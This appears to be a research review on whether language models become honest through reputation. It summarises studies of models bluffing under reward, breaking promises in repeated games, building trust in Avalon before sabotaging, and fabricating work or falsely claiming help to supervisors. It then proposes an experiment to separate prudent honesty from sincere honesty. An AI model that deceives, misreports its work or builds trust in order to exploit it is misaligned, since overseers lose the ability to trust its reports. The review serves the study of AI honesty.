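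Human writing also includes text by swindlers, and post-training has to select one character from many. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model entering post-training could fill in the character of an AI assistant as either genuinely well-meaning or deceptive. The two might give the same answers and earn the same scores while raters are checking. What the model has read about AI could then influence which one it becomes.

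*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence that training can shift a model's character without obviously changing its behaviour. Researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of a model exploiting flaws in its reward. The trained model gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a comparison model. The researchers treat this as a possible early warning of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results as a sign that a model may also adopt different characters in different settings. If so, a model that is honest in ordinary conversation may not be honest when it writes code.

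A model may lose even a well-chosen character under further reward. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models matched human behaviour less closely in every area of psychology it examined, and that the gap was wider in newer generations. However, the gap was largest in reasoning and in how people process language, and a model can lose a human bias without becoming less sincere.

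The experiments with reward are more worrying. Williams and colleagues began with a model that behaved well in nearly all their settings because of earlier safety training, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of feedback. In the logic puzzles, 99 percent of a model's verdicts were honest at the start. In the runs where honesty collapsed most completely, which had a reward that favoured bluffing, at most 3 percent were honest by the end.

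Bottman and Oblomkov checked whether such models had become confused. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish valid puzzles, where the conclusion followed, from invalid ones. In the models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked a random valid puzzle above a random invalid one 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models apparently still represented whether the conclusion followed, but their answers no longer reflected it. Their original honesty came from training on puzzles, though, so a disposition learned from a vast body of human writing could be harder to remove.

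The results of Tice and colleagues are more encouraging about what can last, but their post-training used example answers and fixed pairs of better and worse answers rather than a long search for whatever earns the most reward. When developers do run such a search, the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour can help preserve an inherited habit of honesty.

The order of training can also help. In the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs, then switched to a reward under which the original model's honesty had fallen to between 4 and 15 percent. The model trained first on proofs stayed at least 67 percent honest in all three runs. It had become better at proving its honest answers, so honesty now earned more reward than bluffing. This kept the model honest without requiring it to value the truth. Inherited sincerity would be under much less pressure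 if later rewards also favored honesty over bluffing.

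## Whether language models become more honest when dealings are repeated

A dishonest shopkeeper who moves to a village may start giving the right change out of prudence, because his customers all know one another. Growing up there may make his daughter sincere, so that she still gives the right change after she moves to a city where nobody knows her.

Researchers can test for either effect in a language model. They can put a finished model into repeated dealings, which it learns about only from its prompt, and see whether it lies less. Or they can train a model on repeated dealings, which changes its parameters, and see whether it then lies less even where nobody keeps a record. The argument from reputation to sincerity requires training to make the model more honest even without a record, as the village did for the daughter. A finished model that lies less in repeated dealings may, like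 the father, be doing so only because a record is kept.

### Promises over ten rounds

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five players, each run by a language model, play six games for ten rounds. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each round had four steps:

1. Each player writes a private plan, covering what it will do and what it will tell the others.
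2. The players announce in turn what they will do, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Each player reads all the announcements and acts.
4. The players learn what everyone announced, did and earned, and give one another trust scores from 1 to 5.

The next round's prompt includes the trust scores and short comments. Announcements are free and non-binding. The table gives the percentage of announcements that players broke when all five used the same model. The researchers ran each game 20 times, so each figure covers 100 decisions.

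| Game | Claude, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | GPT-5.2, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 100 | 6 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 92 |
| Public goods | 100 | 17 | 8 | 97 | 62 | 5 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 95 | 76 | 41 | 86 | 77 | 71 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60 | 68 | 58 | 10 | 19 | 33 |
| El Farol bar | 39 | 45 | 27 | 46 | 32 | 43 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 19 | 11 |

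Averaged over the six games, the rate fell from 66 percent in the first round to 26 percent in the last for Claude, from 64 to 43 percent for GPT-5.2, and from 81 to 62 percent for Llama. So on the whole, finished models kept their word more often as a game went on, but the averages combine very different behaviour.

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 and pays only 1.2 more, so switching always benefits him. But if all five order the expensive dish, each comes out ahead by only 2, when each would have come out ahead by 3 if they had all ordered the cheap one.

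In the first round, every Claude player promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. In the second round, Claude broke only 6 percent of its announcements, because it had stopped promising the cheap dish. Its orders hardly changed, and average earnings stayed at almost exactly 2 throughout, which is what players get when everyone orders the expensive dish. Claude became more honest without becoming more generous, so an experiment that measured only cooperation would have missed the improvement.

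GPT-5.2 kept promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one in 90 to 100 percent of cases, even though the players learned after every round what the others had done. By then the promises probably deceived hardly anyone, since the players' average trust in one another was 1.2 out of 5. A player gains little by starting to tell the truth when nobody believes anyone. But when a single GPT-5.2 played with four Claude players, its deception rate was 21 percent when it announced first and 27 percent when it announced last.

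In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and can put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. By the last round, Claude and GPT-5.2 nearly always did what they announced. Average earnings show that Claude players were by then contributing about 2 tokens each, while GPT-5.2 players were contributing almost nothing and announcing it.

### Broken announcements that are not lies

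Shi and colleagues found a model breaking its announcements more often over time in only one game, the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers, but each player would rather leave it to someone else. GPT-5.2 broke 10 percent of its announcements at first and between 31 and 38 percent from the fourth round on. The researchers suggest that it learned to exploit other players' willingness to volunteer.

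GPT-5.2's private plans suggest a milder explanation. Only 4.5 percent of the broken announcements followed a plan to say one thing and do another. In most of the rest, GPT-5.2 announced what it had planned to do and then did something else. A person breaks her word in a similar way if she sincerely offers to volunteer, then stays home after hearing two others offer. If GPT-5.2 was exploiting the others, it did so badly, because average earnings fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last.

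In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98 percent of its announcements by promising the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and its players earned nearly the full 3 each. The rate of broken announcements is therefore a rough measure of dishonesty and an even rougher measure of harm.

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the diner's dilemma matched a private plan to deceive, but Shi and colleagues note that a plan is text the model has written and may not reflect how it reached its decision. The prompt also has separate questions about what the player will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two could differ.

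All the players had instructions to maximise their own payoff. A model that lies under those instructions may be treating bluffing as part of the game, as a scrupulous person might at poker. The results are therefore weak evidence of how honest a model is in general, whether it lied or told the truth in the game.

### Knowing the past and expecting a future

Shi and colleagues did not run the same games as one-off encounters for comparison. The prompt they print for the first round does not mention any later rounds. By the second round, the players have reason to expect to meet again, but they have also learned how the others behave, so comparing the two rounds would not separate these effects.

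Only the expectation corresponds to the villager's continuation value, but Claude's fall from 100 to 6 percent could have come entirely from what it had learned. A player who has just watched four others break the same promise can see that nobody will believe it next time, and may stop making it without thinking about the future.

A simple experiment could separate the two. At the start of the fifth round, when players have four rounds of history, researchers would tell half of them that the game will continue and the other half that this round is the last. If the prospect of future dealings was keeping players honest, those who expect no more rounds should go back to breaking promises, as people tend to stop cooperating near a known end. The printed prompts never include when a game will finish, so results from the tenth round can't serve as this test.

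### Agents that gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has better controls, though it mainly measures cooperation. The agents play a helping game like Nowak and Sigmund's, and no pair meets twice. In one version, the recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism, and every later player can read it. In the other, nobody posts anything, so each meeting is in effect a one-off.

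The researchers tested eight models five times each. The players read that the game would continue indefinitely, although their scores show that each made only four decisions as a donor. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors helped.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 |
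| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |

The models and payoffs were the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that the prospect of gossip changes how already trained models act. When players knew how many rounds remained, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. They also tended to help less when the instructions gave future earnings less weight.

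A calculating villager would behave this way, and Zhu and colleagues had prompted the models to act as self-interested agents whose only aim was their own long-run payoff. The reasoning models followed the incentives most closely, while some of the chat models helped even when they stood to gain nothing. If that holds more widely, better reasoning might make models more reliable when others are watching and less reliable when nobody is. The chat models may have helped out of settled habit, or they may have failed to work out the game.

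In a further test, donors could report on their own conduct and so could lie about it. The stronger reasoning models remained highly cooperative and honest. Some weaker models refused to help but claimed they had helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run. This test comes closer to measuring truth-telling than the main experiment, but there was still a public record, so the honest reports could also have been calculated.

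### Memory in a game that requires deception

Repeated dealings can also make deception more rewarding, because a liar can build up trust before abusing it. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied this with GPT-5.1 in Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three "good" players try to complete missions and two "evil" players secretly try to sabotage them. Across 188 games, most players kept notes from one game to the next on how each player had behaved. Everyone learned the others' roles when a game ended.

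Players developed reputations that affected later games. In a series of 50 games among the same five players, the two whom the others had described most favourably by the twentieth game went on 46 percent more missions afterwards than the two described least favourably. Players cited past games 105 times when arguing about whom to trust. But the game reassigned roles each time, so a player's honesty in one game was little guide to their honesty in the next. Some players noticed this, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

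Like a swindler who repays small loans first, evil players sometimes let the early missions succeed to gain the others' trust, then sabotaged a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games when Ellawela set the model to reason at medium or high effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games at low effort. The samples are small, and it never happened in six further low-effort games. Still, the result fits the worry that a judge who trusts a good record gives a capable deceiver a reason to build one.

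The study includes 60 games with memory and 60 matched games without it, which is close to a one-shot control for memory, but its main findings on reputation and delayed sabotage are not based on that comparison. Evil players have to deceive the others with or without memory, so even a clean comparison would show more about how models lie than about whether repetition makes them honest.

### A supervisor who remembers

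Work for a single employer is a more ordinary kind of repeated dealing. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consulting project of 14 tasks, each building on earlier ones. One model did the work, with up to three attempts at each task. A second model supervised it, with a memory of earlier exchanges, and kept a running score of its trust in the worker. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, added pressure. After the project, a third model read the whole record and marked where the worker had been deceptive.

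The researchers ran 20 projects with each of 11 models, most of them released in 2025. The share of interactions that the auditor marked as deceptive ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. More deceptive models earned less trust. A supervisor with a memory therefore did not keep most of these models honest.

But the supervisor could do little more than criticise the work and refuse to accept it. It could not dismiss the worker and hire another, so the design left out partner choice, and with it most of what a villager stands to lose. In one case the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify its sources properly, but the model kept citing them wrongly while claiming to have "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability".

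A long project can also create reasons to lie that a single task lacks. A worker who invents a figure in an early task may have to invent others later to stay consistent, and a worker with a good reputation has more to lose by admitting a mistake. Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception" that began with small departures from the instructions and ended in fabrication. Future dealings deter a lie only if the liar expects to lose more by being caught than by admitting the failure the lie would hide.

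The study has no one-shot control. Xu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o deceived in 64 percent of interactions in their simulation but in only 29 percent of cases on another benchmark. The two differ in tasks, pressures and how they count deception, so the gap doesn't show an effect of repetition. A fair control would give the same 14 tasks, with the same background documents and events, to workers and supervisors who had never dealt with each other.

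They did vary how much the auditor could see. An auditor with the full history found 7.1 percent more deceptive interactions than one that saw only the step after each event, so memory made the auditor somewhat better at detecting lies. If memory raised a rater's detection rate by the same proportion, a rater who caught 28 percent of lies would catch 30 percent, the rate at which training began to favour honesty in the earlier example. Memory would make almost no difference for a rater who caught only 10 percent.

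### Training against deception over a whole conversation

All four of these studies kept the models' parameters fixed, but Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) changed them in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. One model played a seller and tried to persuade another model, playing a buyer, to visit a house. The seller knew the facts about five features of the house, and the buyer had to ask about them.

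To measure deception, the researchers estimated what the buyer believed before and after the conversation and compared both with the truth. The score, which they call belief misalignment, includes misleading omissions as well as false statements. Across four kinds of conversation, it matched human judgements of deceptiveness better than the four other measures they tried, with a correlation of 0.79. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward at the end of each conversation that was higher the less the buyer had been misled.

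| Version of the model | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Before any post-training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| KTO, rewarded for success | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| KTO, rewarded for less deception | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| PPO, rewarded for less deception | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The model trained with the PPO algorithm scored 78 percent lower on deception than the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues say performance did not drop significantly, although task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Results varied considerably between conversations.

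The reward penalised deception directly, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition. The two KTO versions suggest that the penalty caused most of the drop in deception. Both learned from whole conversations, but the version rewarded for success misled buyers about as much as the original model, while the version rewarded for less deception misled them much less. The comparison is rough, because the version rewarded for success did not become more successful either.

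The judge knew the truth about the house, but it scored each conversation separately and kept no record of the seller between them. Like RLHS, which judged chatbots after showing the consequences of their advice, this training reduced deception by giving the judge better evidence within an episode. The researchers tested these versions on the same task they used in training, so the seller may have learned to describe houses accurately without becoming more honest about its own work.

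None of these five studies trains one copy of a model on linked episodes and another on separate ones while keeping everything else the same. Together they provide very little evidence about whether having a reputation during training would make a model sincere, though they provide a fair amount about how models respond to having one.

### Why adaptation within a conversation is prudence at most

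A finished model responds to what is in its context window, the text it can take into account when answering. When Claude became more honest in the second round of the diner's dilemma, its parameters were the same as in the first round, and only the text in its context window had changed. Each of the 20 runs started with an empty memory, without the notes from earlier games, and Claude broke every promise in the first round of every run, however honest it had become in the later rounds of other runs.

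Honesty that depends on the notes is at best like that of a dishonest shopkeeper who deals fairly only for fear of being caught. In a game that always keeps a record, the model never has a chance to lie safely, so the results can't show whether it is sincere.

Shi and colleagues say that the fall in broken promises could reflect simple habits triggered by the prompt's wording rather than strategic learning. A model that reads "announced CHEAP but defected" in its notes may leave "CHEAP" out of its own announcement without weighing any future gain or loss.

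The notes may bring out an honest disposition that the model already has from human writing, rather than create one. Similarly, an honest person may lie in a bluffing game with strangers and stop once they become friends. If so, the model's disposition came from earlier training, and the ten rounds only revealed it. Showing that it was there would still require a test in which the model could lie safely.

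Honesty that comes from prudence is still worth having, since users might never notice how it differs from sincerity as long as the AI system keeps its notes and has future interactions at stake.

### An experiment that would separate prudence from sincerity

The missing experiment would train copies of one model with and without linked judgements, then test them where nobody keeps a record. The task could be to write code and report whether it passed its tests. The experimenters could use a log to identify false reports and expose exactly a quarter of them at random, so that every copy faces the same chance of detection. Otherwise a judge with a memory might catch more lies, and the results would reflect better detection.

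In the earlier example, an honest admission scores 0.4 and an undetected lie scores 1. Training with these scores could take four forms.

| Training | Score for a caught lie | Next ten answers | Average reward credited to a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −1 | No effect | 0.5 |
| Linked | −1 | Lose 0.1 each, charged to the lie | 0.25 |
| Separate, heavier penalty | −2 | No effect | 0.25 |
| Swapped records | −1 | Lose 0.1 each for another copy's lie | 0.5 |

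Linked training should produce more honesty than separate training simply because a caught lie loses more reward in total, so comparing the two would not be enough. The heavier penalty removes this difference by taking the same total at once. If linked training still produced more honest models, the cause would have to be that the reward is lost through later dealings with judges who remember the lie.

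Copies with swapped records also read that they have a record and see it affect their scores, but it reflects conduct that was not their own. If they became as honest as the linked copies, the mere mention of a reputation in the prompt would explain the result.

The experimenters would then give every copy new kinds of task, such as saying whether it had read a document or completed a booking. They would truthfully tell each copy that nobody would check its answer or keep a record, and they would set up the tasks so that a lie helped more than the truth in finishing them. For comparison, each copy would also do similar tasks in which the experimenters kept a record.

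A copy passes this test if it is honest whether or not there is a record. A merely prudent model should fail, because it would be honest only when there is one, though passing does not by itself prove sincerity. If the linked copies passed and those with the heavier penalty did not, the objection from episodic reward would have its first direct support from this kind of test. If both passed equally often, a large enough penalty within the episode would have had the same effect as a reputation. If both failed, linking judgements would not have been enough to produce sincerity, at least on this scale.

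The copies also have to believe that nobody keeps a record. A model trained with records might suspect a hidden record, just as Delton and colleagues' agents could never be sure that an encounter was one-off. The experimenters could vary the stated chance of a record from 0 to 100 percent. If lying becomes more common as the chance falls, the model is calculating. If lying stays rare throughout, the model may be sincere or may not believe the stated chance. Raising the gain from a lie would help to distinguish these two explanations, because a calculating model that suspected a record should still lie once the gain exceeded the most it could lose by being recorded.

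Training should not include tasks in which the model can see that no record is kept and lies succeed. Such tasks would teach the linked copies to recognize when there is no record and lie only then. Models have already shown that they can learn this kind of selective lying from reward.

About 350 test answers from each group would be enough to distinguish a lying rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent, at twice the standard error. But two training runs with the same settings can produce quite different models, so each form of training would need several runs. Even a clear result would cover only temptations of the size and kind tested, since a model that was honest in the test could still lie when it had more to gain.
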